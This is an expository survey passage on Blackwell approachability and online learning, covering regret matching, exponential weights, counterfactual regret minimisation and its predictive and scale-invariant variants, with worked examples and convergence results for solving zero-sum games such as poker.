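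The payoff coordinates may also differ in scale. Suppose the first coordinate of every payoff is at most 0.01 in absolute value and the second at most 1. With the ordinary inner product, Blackwell's strategy guarantees only that each coordinate of the average payoff is at most about 1/√T. If the player shrinks the second coordinate by a factor of 100 before projecting, a bound by Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto gives 0.014/√T for the first and 1.41/√T for the second. The bound also allows the scaling to change over time. If the first coordinate in round t is at most t^(−1/4), the second is at most 1, and the player multiplies the second by t^(−1/4), the bounds are 2/T^(3/4) and 2/√T.

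### Blackwell's strategy as the Euclidean case

Let X be the intersection of C° with the Euclidean unit ball, and let h(x) = ‖x‖²/2. Completing the square shows that follow-the-regularised-leader picks the point of X nearest to η_{t−1}(r_1 + … + r_{t−1}). This point is the projection of the total payoff onto C°, multiplied by the step size and scaled down to length 1 if it is longer. By Moreau's decomposition, it lies on the same ray as Blackwell's direction, so an oracle that gives one action per ray returns the same action as in Blackwell's strategy.

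The step size affects only the length of x_t, which has no effect on play, so the player gets the guarantee for the best step sizes without choosing any. Since Δ = 1/2 and K = 1, the bound is √2M/√T, where M is now the largest Euclidean length of a payoff. (Kwon states 2√2M/√T, which is twice what his theorem gives.) Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto apply Blackwell's recursion to the total payoff and get √(‖r_1‖² + … + ‖r_T‖²)/T, which is at most M/√T and is smaller when most payoffs are short.

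Without a regulariser, the learning algorithm picks the unit vector on the same ray, so Blackwell's strategy is also an instance of follow-the-leader. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* uses this to find targets that the player can approach faster. If the target is compact and its boundary has bounded curvature, the direction changes little between rounds late in the game, and regret grows only logarithmically. For expected payoffs, the distance to the target is then at most

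c(1 + log T)/T, where c = ρDκ₀.

As before, ρ is the largest distance between two payoffs, and D is the largest distance between a payoff and a point of the target. The constant κ₀ bounds the curvature and equals 1 divided by the radius for a ball. If ρ = D = 2 and the target is a ball of radius 1/2, this bound falls below D/√T after about 1,000 rounds. The bound does not apply to orthants or other sets with corners. Drawing pure actions usually brings the rate back to 1/√T.

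### Targets that are not cones

If the target is a bounded closed convex set S, the player can run the conversion on the lifted cone described earlier, the set of non-negative multiples of the vectors (κ, s) with s in S. Any positive κ works, and Abernethy and colleagues use κ = 1. A comparison of distances then turns the result into a guarantee for S.

Let L be the length of the longest vector in S. If λ(κ, s) is the point of the cone nearest to (κ, y), the triangle inequality gives

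‖y − s‖ ≤ ‖y − λs‖ + |1 − λ|‖s‖.

The squared distance from (κ, y) to the cone is ‖y − λs‖² + κ²(1 − λ)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance from y to S is at most √(1 + L²/κ²) times the distance from (κ, y) to the cone. For κ = 1, this factor is slightly smaller than the 1 + L that Abernethy and colleagues obtain from similar triangles.

A larger κ reduces the factor but lengthens the payoffs. If the original payoffs have length at most R, combining the factor with the bound M/√T for cones gives

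distance to S ≤ √(1 + L²/κ²) √(κ² + R²)/√T.

The right-hand side is smallest at κ = √(RL), where it equals (R + L)/√T. If we know only that D ≤ R + L, the general bound D/√T guarantees nothing better, so lifting with this κ does not weaken the guarantee. A poor choice of κ can make the bound much larger. If R = L = 100, the bound is 200/√T for κ = 100 and 10,001/√T for κ = 1.

*An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* avoids the lift. Its starting point is the formula

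d(y, S) = max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨y, x⟩ − σ_S(x).

The learning algorithm now chooses a direction x_t from the whole unit ball, and its reward in round t is ⟨r_t, x_t⟩ − σ_S(x_t). This reward is concave in x_t because −σ_S is concave, so the problem is one of online convex optimisation, for which many algorithms are known. The half-space condition for S gives the player an action that makes the reward non-positive, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

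One such algorithm is online gradient descent, which moves x_t in the direction r_t − s_t, where s_t is a point of S that maximises ⟨s, x_t⟩. If the result lies outside the unit ball, the algorithm moves it back. The player never projects onto S, which helps when S has a complicated shape but is easy to optimise over. The proven bound is 4√2D/√T, which has a worse constant than the D/√T bound for Blackwell's strategy.

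### Solving regret problems by approachability

The equivalence also runs the other way. Let A be any compact convex set of actions, and suppose the player earns ⟨b, a⟩ when the opponent plays b. Abernethy and colleagues add one dimension and define the payoff as

r(a,b) = (−⟨b, a⟩, b).

For any alternative a′ in A,

⟨r(a,b), (1, a′)⟩ = ⟨b, a′⟩ − ⟨b, a⟩,

which is the regret against a′ in that round. The target C is the set of vectors y with ⟨y, (1, a′)⟩ ≤ 0 for every a′ in A. The vectors (1, a′) form a generator X of C°, and σ_X(r̄_T) is exactly the largest average regret.

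The B-set condition takes one line to check. For the direction (1, a′), the player plays a′, and the inner product is zero for every b. Abernethy and colleagues instead use the response condition, which holds because a player who knows b can choose a best reply and have no regret.

An approachability algorithm that brings the Euclidean distance down to δ therefore gives an average regret of at most √(1 + L²)δ, where L is now the length of the longest vector in A. Suppose A and the opponent's set are both [−1, 1]. Payoffs have length at most √2, so Blackwell's strategy has average regret of at most 2/√T. Suppose it starts with a = 0. If b = 1, the total payoff is (0, 1), and its projection onto C° is (1/2, 1/2), a multiple of (1, 1), so the player plays 1. If the opponent then plays −1, the total payoff becomes (1, 0), which is in C°, and the player returns to 0. The player needs no step size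 and does not have to know T.

Converting a learning algorithm into an approachability strategy for this game gives back the original algorithm. The algorithm picks (1, a_t), the oracle returns a_t, and the payoff vector ranks the alternatives the same way b_t does. Every ⟨r_t, x_t⟩ is zero, so the average regret equals σ_X(r̄_T), with no loss from the conversion.

The extra dimension is unnecessary if some vector u satisfies ⟨u, a⟩ = 1 for every action a, as the vector of ones does on the simplex. Gordon's method keeps the running total of b − ⟨b, a⟩u, whose inner product with a′ is the regret against a′. In each round the player computes the gradient of a convex potential function at this total and scales it to obtain a point of A. The potential is at most zero on the target cone and grows outside it. The gradient's inner product with the new regret vector is non-positive, so the potential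 rises by at most a constant per round, as the squared distance does in Blackwell's proof. Different potentials give exponential weights and regret matching.

Gordon tested an algorithm of this kind on a poker game with one card per player and a 13-card deck. When both players used it, their strategies approached minimax play within a few hundred hands. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the algorithm learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

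### When the conversion loses the rate

Translating a game into a regret problem can make it harder. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* proves this with a game in which the player has d + 1 pure actions, with d at least 2. The payoff has one coordinate for each of the first d actions, and coordinate i is

a(1)(b(i) − b(1)) + … + a(d)(b(i) − b(d)).

The target is the negative orthant. A player who always chooses the last action receives the zero vector, so she stays in the target. But the corresponding learning problem includes the payoff vectors that would arise if she mixed the first d actions evenly, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(T log d) against these vectors.

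How much the player loses depends on her oracle. If it always returns the last action, the learning algorithm receives only zero vectors and the average payoff stays at zero. But an oracle may instead respond to the direction x by playing the first d actions with probabilities x_1 to x_d. This satisfies the B-set condition, since the inner product is always zero, but the player then faces an ordinary regret problem, with its slower rate. The paper also constructs a variant in which no single action is always best and the gap between the two rates can still be arbitrarily large.

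An exact translation exists if regret is measured against transformations of the learner's own actions. For every φ in some class, she compares her earnings with what she would have earned by replacing each action a_t with φ(a_t). The transformations may be improper, meaning that they can map her actions to points she is not allowed to play.

In the translation, the learner's action is a pair of a direction x′ and an action a, and the learner receives ⟨r(a,b), x′⟩. The alternative for a direction x replaces x′ with x′ + x, which may lie outside X. This raises the payoff by ⟨r(a,b), x⟩, so the largest regret after T rounds is exactly Tσ_X(r̄_T).

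The paper then examines when linear changes of variables can turn such a problem into a more familiar one. A problem with three actions in which regret against action i is multiplied by i is not equivalent to any ordinary regret problem, but it is equivalent to a regret problem whose transformations stay inside the action set. Some other improper problems have no such equivalent. Approachability and regret minimisation are thus equivalent in that an algorithm for either can be used to solve the other, but their best rates may differ.

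### Approximate optimisation and several targets

The conversion assumes that the player can compute the oracle's answer. This may be impractical if her actions are, say, vertex covers of a large graph. Finding a minimum-weight cover is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm finds one with at most twice the minimum weight. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* studies games with non-negative payoffs, treated as losses, in which the player can optimise over her own actions only to within a factor α > 1.

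A player who uses an approximation algorithm may be unable to approach the original target S or even its scaled copy αS. Suppose she chooses a number a between 1 and α, the opponent can only choose b = 1, the payoff is (a, b), and S contains only (1, 1). The algorithm can return α in every round without violating its guarantee. Her payoff is then always (α, 1), but αS contains only (α, α). She can still approach the set of vectors that are no larger in any coordinate than some vector of αS, and this set contains (α, 1).

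The paper's algorithm computes a point that satisfies the required inequality but may not be an allowed action. It also computes an allowed action that is no larger in any coordinate, so playing that action instead cannot increase the losses. The rate remains of order 1/√T, and T rounds require order T² calls to the approximation algorithm. If optimising over the opponent's actions is also only possible to within a factor β < 1, the scaling becomes α/β and the number of calls for the player's set rises to order T³.

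*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* extends the conversion to several targets, using a learning algorithm for each and the oracle for weighted averages described earlier. The paper applies this to omniprediction, where the goal is to find one predictor that does well under every loss function in a family. For k classes and a broad family of losses, the method reaches accuracy ε with on the order of k(1/ε)^(k+1) examples.

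### Gradient equilibrium

Gradient equilibrium is a newer goal in online optimisation. In round t, the player chooses a decision θ_t and then sees a loss function whose gradient at θ_t is g_t(θ_t). Her decisions achieve gradient equilibrium if the average of these gradients tends to zero.

An average gradient that tends to zero doesn't imply low regret, or vice versa. If the loss is always θ²/2 and the player alternates between 1 and −1, the average gradient tends to zero, but she loses 1/2 per round when she could have lost nothing by always playing 0. If the loss is always |θ| and she plays θ_t = 1/t, her average regret tends to zero, but the gradient is 1 in every round.

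Lee and colleagues proved in June 2026 that gradient equilibrium and approachability are nevertheless equivalent as algorithmic problems. An algorithm for either yields an algorithm for the other whose error is larger by at most a constant factor. In one direction, the decision is the player's action, the loss function is the opponent's, the payoff is the negative gradient, and the target is the origin. The distance from the average payoff to the target is then the length of the average gradient. Since the polar of the origin is the whole space, Blackwell's condition says that

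for every direction x there is a decision θ with ⟨g(θ), x⟩ ≥ 0 for every loss in the class.

Lee and colleagues identify this condition as necessary and sufficient for gradient equilibrium. Earlier work had only a sufficient condition, called restorativity. When the decision set is unbounded, the necessary condition is slightly weaker, because the inner product need only get arbitrarily close to being non-negative. For example, the single loss log(1 + exp(−θ)) has a negative gradient everywhere, so no decision satisfies the original inequality at x = 1, but the decisions θ_t = t still drive the average gradient to zero.

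Conversely, an algorithm for gradient equilibrium supplies the directions for an approachability strategy. The standard algorithm is gradient descent with a constant step size η. If it starts at zero and uses the negated payoffs as gradients, its iterate is η times the total payoff, which points in Blackwell's direction when the target is the origin.

The forecaster who wants to miss on a fraction α of days can use the same algorithm. Suppose each day's value lies between 0 and B, and she announces an upper limit θ_t, which misses if the value exceeds it. The pinball loss, a standard loss for estimating quantiles, has gradient α on a hit and α − 1 on a miss, so gradient descent with step size η raises the limit by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowers it by ηα after a hit. A negative limit always misses and a limit of B or more always hits, so if θ_1 is between 0 and B, every later limit is within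 B + η of it. After T days with M misses, the limit has changed by η(M − αT). Her miss rate M/T therefore differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT), which is 0.011 for B = 1, η = 0.1 and T = 1,000.

Lee and colleagues use the equivalence to carry over stronger guarantees from regret minimisation to gradient equilibrium. Some of the resulting algorithms have smaller error when gradients are predictable, and others have guarantees that hold over every interval of rounds. In the other direction, gradient descent with a constant step size yields regret-minimising algorithms that need neither the number of rounds nor a bound on the payoffs in advance.

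## Case: competing with the best single action

External regret is the usual name for the regret introduced earlier, measured against each of d fixed actions. Coordinate i of the payoff is

r(a,b)_i = b(i) − ⟨b, a⟩.

and the target is the negative orthant. In this section every b(i) lies between 0 and 1 unless a game has its own payoffs, so each coordinate of r(a,b) lies between −1 and 1.

Kwon traces the problem to a 1957 paper by Hannan and credits Blackwell with reducing it to approachability in an earlier paper, from 1954. Blackwell's payoff vector consisted of the player's earnings and the frequencies of the opponent's moves. His target contained the vectors whose earnings are at least what the best action would earn against those frequencies. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell later used the vector of regrets instead, which turns the target into an orthant and gives a much simpler strategy.

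### Checking the condition

The polar of the negative orthant is the positive orthant, which the simplex generates, so the player only needs an action for each probability vector x. The coordinates of x sum to 1, and therefore

⟨r(a,b), x⟩ = ⟨b, x⟩ − ⟨b, a⟩ = ⟨b, x − a⟩.

If the coordinates of x sum to 1, playing a = x makes this 0 for every b. For any other nonzero x in the positive orthant, the player divides x by the sum of its coordinates and plays the result. The negative orthant is therefore a B-set.

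Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, explains the zero by symmetry. The regret against action i for having played j is b(i) − b(j), and the regret against j for having played i is its negative. When the player mixes actions with the same weights that x puts on the regrets, the two regrets in each pair get equal weight and cancel.

No mixed action a other than x works, because some action i then has a(i) < x_i, and an opponent who assigns payoff 1 to i and 0 to the rest makes the inner product positive. Each ray therefore determines the oracle's answer, and the strategies below differ only in how they choose the direction.

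### One round of regret matching

Let R_t be the vector of total regrets after t rounds, and let [R_t]_+ be R_t with its negative coordinates replaced by zero. Blackwell's strategy takes its direction from [R_t]_+, as Farina (2023) derives step by step in *Blackwell Approachability*. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If no regret is positive, she may play anything. Hart and Mas-Colell named this strategy regret matching.

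Suppose there are three actions and the total regrets are (4, −1, 2). The positive parts are (4, 0, 2), which sum to 6, so the player mixes with probabilities (2/3, 0, 1/3). The opponent then reveals the payoffs (1, 0, 0.5).

- The player earns 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.
- Her regrets for the round are (1/6, −5/6, −1/3).
- Their inner product with (4, 0, 2) is 4/6 − 2/3 = 0, as the condition promised.

The total regrets become (25/6, −11/6, 5/3), and the next mixed action is (5/7, 0, 2/7). The squared distance from the total to the negative orthant rises from 20 to about 20.14. Because the inner product is zero, the increase is only the squared length of the new regrets in the first and third coordinates, 1/36 + 4/36.

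As in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, this squared distance grows by at most ‖r_t‖² in round t. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ‖r_t‖² is at most d − 1, which it reaches when the player's action pays 0 and all the others pay 1. So after T rounds, the total regret for each action is at most √((d − 1)T), and the average regret is at most √((d − 1)/T).

### A second generator and a better rate

Regret matching comes from the Euclidean generator, the part of the unit ball that lies in the positive orthant. If the player instead uses the simplex with the entropy regulariser h(x) = x_1 log x_1 + … + x_d log x_d, follow-the-regularised-leader chooses

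a_t(i) proportional to exp(ηR_{t−1}(i)).

This is the exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge. The player can use total payoffs in place of total regrets, because the two differ by the same amount in every coordinate and normalisation removes that difference. For total regrets (4, −1, 2) and η = 0.5, the probabilities are about (0.69, 0.06, 0.25). The second action keeps a small probability even though its regret is negative.

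For a fixed step size, a short proof gives a better constant than the general theorem. Let W_t be the sum of exp(ηR_t(i)) over all actions. Since a_t(i) is exp(ηR_{t−1}(i))/W_{t−1}, the ratio W_t/W_{t−1} is the average of exp(ηr_t(i)) under the mixed action a_t. The regrets r_t(i) average to zero under a_t and lie in an interval of length 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the ratio is at most exp(η²/8). W_0 is d, and exp(η max_i R_T(i)) is at most W_T. Taking logarithms gives

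max_i R_T(i) ≤ (log d)/η + ηT/8,

which equals √(T(log d)/2) at the best step size, η = √(8(log d)/T). A player who doesn't know T in advance can use decreasing step sizes, and the bound on average regret from Kwon's theorem is then 2√((log d)/T).

The following table gives the bounds on average regret for T = 100,000.

| Number of actions | Regret matching | Exponential weights, T unknown | Exponential weights, T known |
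|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0032 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.0095 | 0.0096 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.0059 |

With 1,000 actions, regret matching needs about 10 million rounds before its bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01. Exponential weights needs about 276,000 rounds, or about 35,000 if the player knows T. If she draws pure actions but still uses expected regrets to choose her mixed actions, sampling adds at most 0.0096 to any entry in the table, with probability 99%.

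Regret matching can incur regret of order √(dT), so a better proof could not remove the factor √d from its bound. Suppose that for the first T/2 rounds the opponent sets each action's payoff by a separate fair coin toss. Typically a sizeable share of the actions then have positive regrets of order √T, so [R_t]_+ has length of order √(dT). From then on, one of these actions always has payoff 1 and the others have payoff 0. Under regret matching the length of [R_t]_+ never shrinks, because the squared positive part is convex and the inner product is zero. But the other regrets keep falling until none of them is positive. Only one coordinate of [R_t]_+ is then nonzero, so the player's regret against that action is of order √(dT). This takes on the order of √(dT) further rounds, which fit in the remaining T/2 once T is large compared with d.

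Coin tosses also show that exponential weights is close to the best possible. If d fair coins are each tossed T times, with d large and T much larger, the coin with the most heads has about √(T(log d)/2) more heads than the average, the same expression as in the bound.

Regret matching and its variants became the standard tools for solving large games despite these figures, partly because the number of actions d is often small at each decision. A poker player choosing between folding, calling and a few raises has a small d, where the two bounds are close, as the table's first two rows show. Another reason is that regret matching has no step size. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves its mixed actions unchanged, whereas exponential weights would need a new η.

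### When both players have low regret

Two low-regret algorithms can compute an equilibrium of a zero-sum game by playing against each other. Let G be the payoff matrix. In round t, the first player uses the mixed action a_t, the second uses q_t, and the first receives ⟨a_t, Gq_t⟩ from the second. The first player's payoff list for the round is Gq_t, and the second player's is −Gᵀa_t. Let ā and q̄ be their average mixed actions over T rounds, and let u be the first player's average payoff.

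Suppose both have average regret at most ε. For the first player this means that

max_i (Gq̄)_i − u ≤ ε,

since the best fixed action in hindsight is a best reply to the opponent's average. For the second player,

u − min_j (Gᵀā)_j ≤ ε.

Adding the two inequalities removes u:

max_i (Gq̄)_i − min_j (Gᵀā)_j ≤ 2ε.

The left side is the duality gap of the pair of average strategies (ā, q̄). The payoff ⟨ā, Gq̄⟩ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, and the pair is a 2ε-equilibrium.

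In *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) state the result as an identity between the gap and the sum of the two average regrets. The sum cannot be negative, even if one player's regret is. The identity gives another proof of the minimax theorem for matrix games, because the gap goes to zero when both players use regret matching, and the values of committing first and replying second differ by at most the gap. If each player has 1,000 actions and payoffs have a range of 1, the table's bounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.20 after 100,000 rounds of regret matching, and at most 0.033 after as many rounds of exponential weights with T unknown.

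### One learner at every decision point

Poker is a zero-sum game, but writing it as a matrix is impractical. A pure strategy specifies an action for every situation the player might face, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Even in Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and one bet, each player has six decision points with two choices at each, which makes 64 pure strategies.

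Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007, avoids the matrix by running a separate regret-matching learner at each of the player's decision points. A decision point is a combination of her own cards and the betting she has seen. In Kuhn poker, she runs six learners with two regrets each.

A learner needs a payoff for each of its actions. The counterfactual value of an action at a decision point is the expected payoff from taking it there and following the current strategy afterwards, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that point. This leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, as if she had tried to reach it.

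These local regrets control the regret of the whole strategy. Take any fixed alternative strategy, and change the player's current strategy into it one decision point at a time, from the start of the game downwards. When the turn of a point I comes, the player already follows the alternative above I and still follows the current strategy below it. The change at I therefore alters her expected payoff by

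(probability that her own choices under the alternative lead to I) × (local regret at I against the alternative's choice there).

The total regret against the alternative is the sum of these changes over all decision points and rounds. Each probability is at most 1, so the total is no more than the sum of the positive local regrets. If every learner has local regret of order √T, so does the whole strategy, and the zero-sum bound then gives an approximate equilibrium with error of order 1/√T. This argument requires players to remember their own past cards and moves.

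To compute her average strategy, the player weights each round's mixed action at a decision point by her own probability of reaching that point in that round. A simple average would give too much weight to rounds in which she would rarely have reached the point.

Counterfactual values are large at decision points that opponents reach often and tiny at those they rarely reach. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to use regret matching inside CFR, since other learners might need a different step size at each of a very large number of decision points.

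### Regret matching plus

Regret matching can be slow to return to an action that used to be bad. Suppose an action has total regret −1,000 when the opponent changes her play so that this action pays 1 and every other action pays 0. As long as some other action has positive regret, the player gives this action no probability for 1,000 rounds while its regret climbs back to zero.

Oskari Tammelin's regret matching plus, published in 2014, removes negative totals after every round. The player keeps a vector Q_t, starting at zero, and updates it by

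Q_t = [Q_{t−1} + r_t]_+,

then plays in proportion to Q_t. In the same situation, the neglected action has a positive entry after one round. In the three-action example, regret matching plus stores (25/6, 0, 5/3) where regret matching stores (25/6, −11/6, 5/3). The next mixed action is the same, but the second action no longer has a deficit to work off.

The worst-case bound does not change. Removing negative entries can only raise the totals, so Q_t is at least R_t in every coordinate. The inner product of Q_{t−1} with r_t is again zero, and the squared length of Q_t grows by at most d − 1 per round. Kroer's notes list regret of order √(dT) for both methods. In practice, removing negative entries gives a much larger advantage than one would expect from these bounds.

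CFR+ uses regret matching plus at every decision point and gives later rounds more weight in the average. It also alternates: the second player updates her strategy after seeing the first player's new one, instead of both updating together. Alternation breaks the proof of the zero-sum bound, because the two regrets now refer to different pairs of strategies. The first player's regret compares a_t with q_t, while the second player's compares a_t with her previous strategy q_{t−1}. As Nguyen and colleagues write it, the gap times T is no longer the sum of the regrets but that sum plus

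⟨a_1, G(q_1 − q_0)⟩ + … + ⟨a_T, G(q_T − q_{T−1})⟩.

Neil Burch and colleagues repaired the proof for regret matching plus in 2019, using the fact that the new mixed action never does worse than the old one against the payoffs just seen. The improvement is ⟨r_t, Q_t⟩ divided by the sum of the coordinates of Q_t. Since ⟨r_t, Q_{t−1}⟩ = 0, the numerator equals ⟨r_t, Q_t − Q_{t−1}⟩. Each coordinate of Q moves in the direction of its regret or stays the same, so every term in this product is non-negative. The second player's improvement is the first player's loss, so every term in the extra sum is at most zero, and alternation can only lower the bound.

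Cepheus, the program that essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em in 2015, used CFR+. Libratus, which beat top professionals at the no-limit game, also relied on alternating updates.

### Predicting the next payoff

For years regret matching plus was a heuristic improvement on regret matching, although it had a proof. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, showed that it can be derived from online mirror descent. When converting a learning algorithm into an approachability strategy, they let the algorithm choose its direction from the whole positive orthant instead of a compact generator. With the regulariser ‖x‖²/2, follow-the-regularised-leader then picks η[R_{t−1}]_+, and dividing by the sum of coordinates gives regret matching. Online mirror descent, the other standard algorithm for online linear optimisation, moves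 its previous direction by η times the latest regret vector and projects the result back onto the orthant. This gives ηQ_{t−1}, which normalises to regret matching plus. In both cases the step size η cancels when the player normalises.

Both learning algorithms have predictive versions, which receive a guess of the next payoff vector before they choose. Let m_t be a forecast of the payoff list b_t. Predictive regret matching plus forms

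v_t = m_t − ⟨m_t, a_{t−1}⟩ in every coordinate,

and plays in proportion to [Q_{t−1} + v_t]_+. It then updates Q_t with the true regrets, as before. The usual forecast is that the last payoffs will repeat. In the running example this adds (1/6, −5/6, −1/3) to (25/6, 0, 5/3), and the next mixed action becomes (13/17, 0, 4/17), or about (0.76, 0, 0.24), instead of (0.71, 0, 0.29).

The guarantee depends on how good the forecasts are. The regret of predictive mirror descent is at most 1/(2η) + ηS, where S = ‖r_1 − v_1‖² + … + ‖r_T − v_T‖². Because η doesn't affect play, the player gets the bound for the best η, which is √(2S). *Predictive Blackwell approachability* (Farina, 2021) proves that the same expression, divided by T, bounds the distance to any closed convex cone that is a B-set.

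The formula for v_t uses a_{t−1} because the player has not yet chosen a_t. So even if she forecasts the payoffs perfectly, r_t and v_t differ by ⟨b_t, a_t − a_{t−1}⟩ in every coordinate. Good predictions therefore help only if her mixed action changes little from round to round.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm tested the method on 18 zero-sum games. Their algorithm, PCFR+, uses predictive regret matching plus at each decision point, with alternating updates and an average that weights round t by t². They compared it with CFR+ and two variants that discount old regrets, linear CFR and discounted CFR. They measured the duality gap after a given number of iterations, since all the methods need almost the same computation per iteration.

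- In Battleship and a pursuit-evasion game, the gap of PCFR+ was smaller by three to six orders of magnitude after 500 iterations and by about ten after 2,000.
- In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, the advantage was between half an order and one order of magnitude.
- In a poker endgame from a match that Libratus played, PCFR+ did about as well as CFR+ and worse than discounted CFR. Discounted CFR also won in Leduc poker, a small two-round game.

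Forecast accuracy explains much of this pattern. The average error quickly fell to around 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel and 10⁻³ in the poker endgame. The different averaging rules could have confounded the comparison, so the researchers also ran CFR+ with weights t². This slowed CFR+ in every game except poker and Liar's Dice but did not change the main conclusions.

### How small regrets cause unstable play

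The worst-case rate of PCFR+ was still 1/√T, even though other predictive algorithms reach 1/T in zero-sum games. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, showed that the slower rate can occur. The cause is the division by the sum of coordinates. A small move in Q, from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), makes the player switch completely from one action to the other.

Such jumps happen only when Q is short, which means that the player's own regret is low. She has nothing to complain about, but her opponent faces payoffs that are hard to predict. Their example is the game with payoff matrix

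- first row: 3, 0, −3;
- second row: 0, 3, −4;
- third row: 0, 0, 1.

Under predictive regret matching plus, the first player's mixed action kept changing rapidly while her total regret stayed near zero. The second player's mixed action was stable, but his total regret grew roughly like √T. The gap depends on the sum of the two regrets, so his regret alone was enough to slow convergence. Over the last million iterations, the gap fell like T^(−0.496) under predictive regret matching plus and like T^(−0.497) under alternating regret matching plus.

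The paper proposes either restarting whenever Q gets too short or cutting off the corner of the orthant near the origin so that Q never enters it. Cutting off the corner keeps the sum of the players' regrets bounded, and the gap falls at rate 1/T. But it requires tuning a step size, and according to Zhang and colleagues, smoothing the updates also slows the method in practice.

Zhang and colleagues' own 2025 method keeps the advantages of having no parameters. The length of Q acts as the inverse of a step size, since a regret vector of a given length turns a long Q less than a short one. In ordinary predictive regret matching plus, this length can shrink, so the steps can grow again in later rounds. The new method adds the forecast to Q and then subtracts the same number from every coordinate, chosen so that the positive part of the result is exactly as long as Q was before the forecast was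 added. As a result, the length never decreases from one round to the next. Zhang and colleagues proved a rate of 1/T for the average strategies, and in benchmark games the method matched or beat predictive regret matching plus. It needs two evaluations of the payoffs per round, because it first computes a tentative pair of strategies and uses the payoffs there as its forecast.

### From average strategies to current ones

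The zero-sum bound applies to the players' average strategies, and their strategies in any one round may be far from equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose the two players cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. After each full cycle, both have zero regret and their average strategies are exactly the equilibrium, yet in every round the losing player could have gained 2 by switching.

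If the current strategies converged, a solver would not have to store a second, averaged copy of the strategy, which takes significant memory in large games. Averaging is also awkward when a neural network represents the strategy. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, tested four methods on the 3×3 game above, whose only equilibrium is (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) against (1/3, 5/12, 1/4). After 100,000 iterations, the current strategies still had a gap of order 0.1 under regret matching plus, with or without alternation, and under predictive regret matching plus with simultaneous updates. Predictive regret matching plus with alternation converged quickly. The researchers proved that smoothed versions converge, and that versions that also restart converge at a linear rate, meaning that the gap shrinks at least geometrically.

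In 2026 several groups obtained convergence without smoothing or restarts. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, studied the length-preserving method of Zhang and colleagues. They proved that the length of each player's Q rises to a finite limit, so the effective step size converges, and that the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium in which every unused action is strictly worse, convergence is linear if the limiting step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. The method sets that step size itself, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be small enough. In simulations of 216 random games, it was small enough in all 184 where the researchers could determine the limit numerically.

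Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, removed the need for the second payoff evaluation by using the last observed payoffs as the forecast, and kept the 1/T rate for averages. The best of the first T strategy pairs has a gap of order 1/√T, and the current pair approaches the set of equilibria. In November, Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, added explicit linear rates for this version. At best, the error is multiplied by 1/√2 each round. The rates apply when the limiting step size, measured in units set by the payoff matrix, is below 1/√3 for simultaneous updates or 2/3 for alternating ones. Of their 240 random games, 163 had a mixed equilibrium of the kind this condition requires, and all 163 met it.

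Nguyen and colleagues took a different route and simply halved the forecast. In the running example the player then uses (17/23, 0, 6/23), between the mixed actions with no forecast and with a full one. The length of Q can still shrink, but

‖Q_t‖² − ½‖Q_t − Q_{t−1}‖²

never does, and this is enough control for the proof. With alternating updates, the averages converge at rate 1/T and the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium. They also showed that one half is the only fixed multiple of the forecast for which their regret inequality holds against every bounded sequence of payoffs. Other multiples might still converge in self-play, for different reasons.

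For this method, whether the current strategies converge can depend on the order of updates. Nguyen and colleagues built a game from rock-paper-scissors by adding a fourth action that is always worse. They added it only to move the players off the uniform starting point, which would otherwise already be the equilibrium. The players return to equilibrium when they alternate updates, but when they update simultaneously, both use the same mixed action in every round and the gap never settles below 1/√3.

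They then ran the half forecast inside CFR on 15 games, with three target accuracies for each. In the 33 comparisons where at least one method reached the target, the half forecast needed fewer iterations than the full forecast in 20, more in 6, and about the same in 7. The largest differences were in pursuit-evasion, where the full forecast took 66 times as many iterations to reach an accuracy of 10⁻⁶. In Battleship, the half forecast was two to three times slower. A forecast multiplied by one third did nearly as well overall, although it has no convergence proof for alternating play. On subgames of no-limit hold'em, a discounted version of CFR+ was still the fastest.

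Most of these proofs are for matrix games, but solvers use the methods inside CFR, where each learner's payoffs depend on what learners at later decision points do. Zhang and colleagues show that in sequential games with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, the best strategy pair so far has a gap of order 1/√T. Alternating PCFR+ with the full forecast has no general convergence guarantee even in matrix games, but Obscuro uses it as its equilibrium solver. Obscuro was the first program to play at a superhuman level in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

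## Case: choosing m items out of d

Suppose an investor splits her money equally among three of ten shares each day, then sees how all ten have moved. In general, the player picks m of d items in each round and the opponent picks a list b of item values, each between −1 and 1. The player earns the sum of the values of her items, then sees the whole list. She competes with the best fixed selection in hindsight. Researchers call this online combinatorial optimisation, and the case m = 1 is the problem of the previous section.

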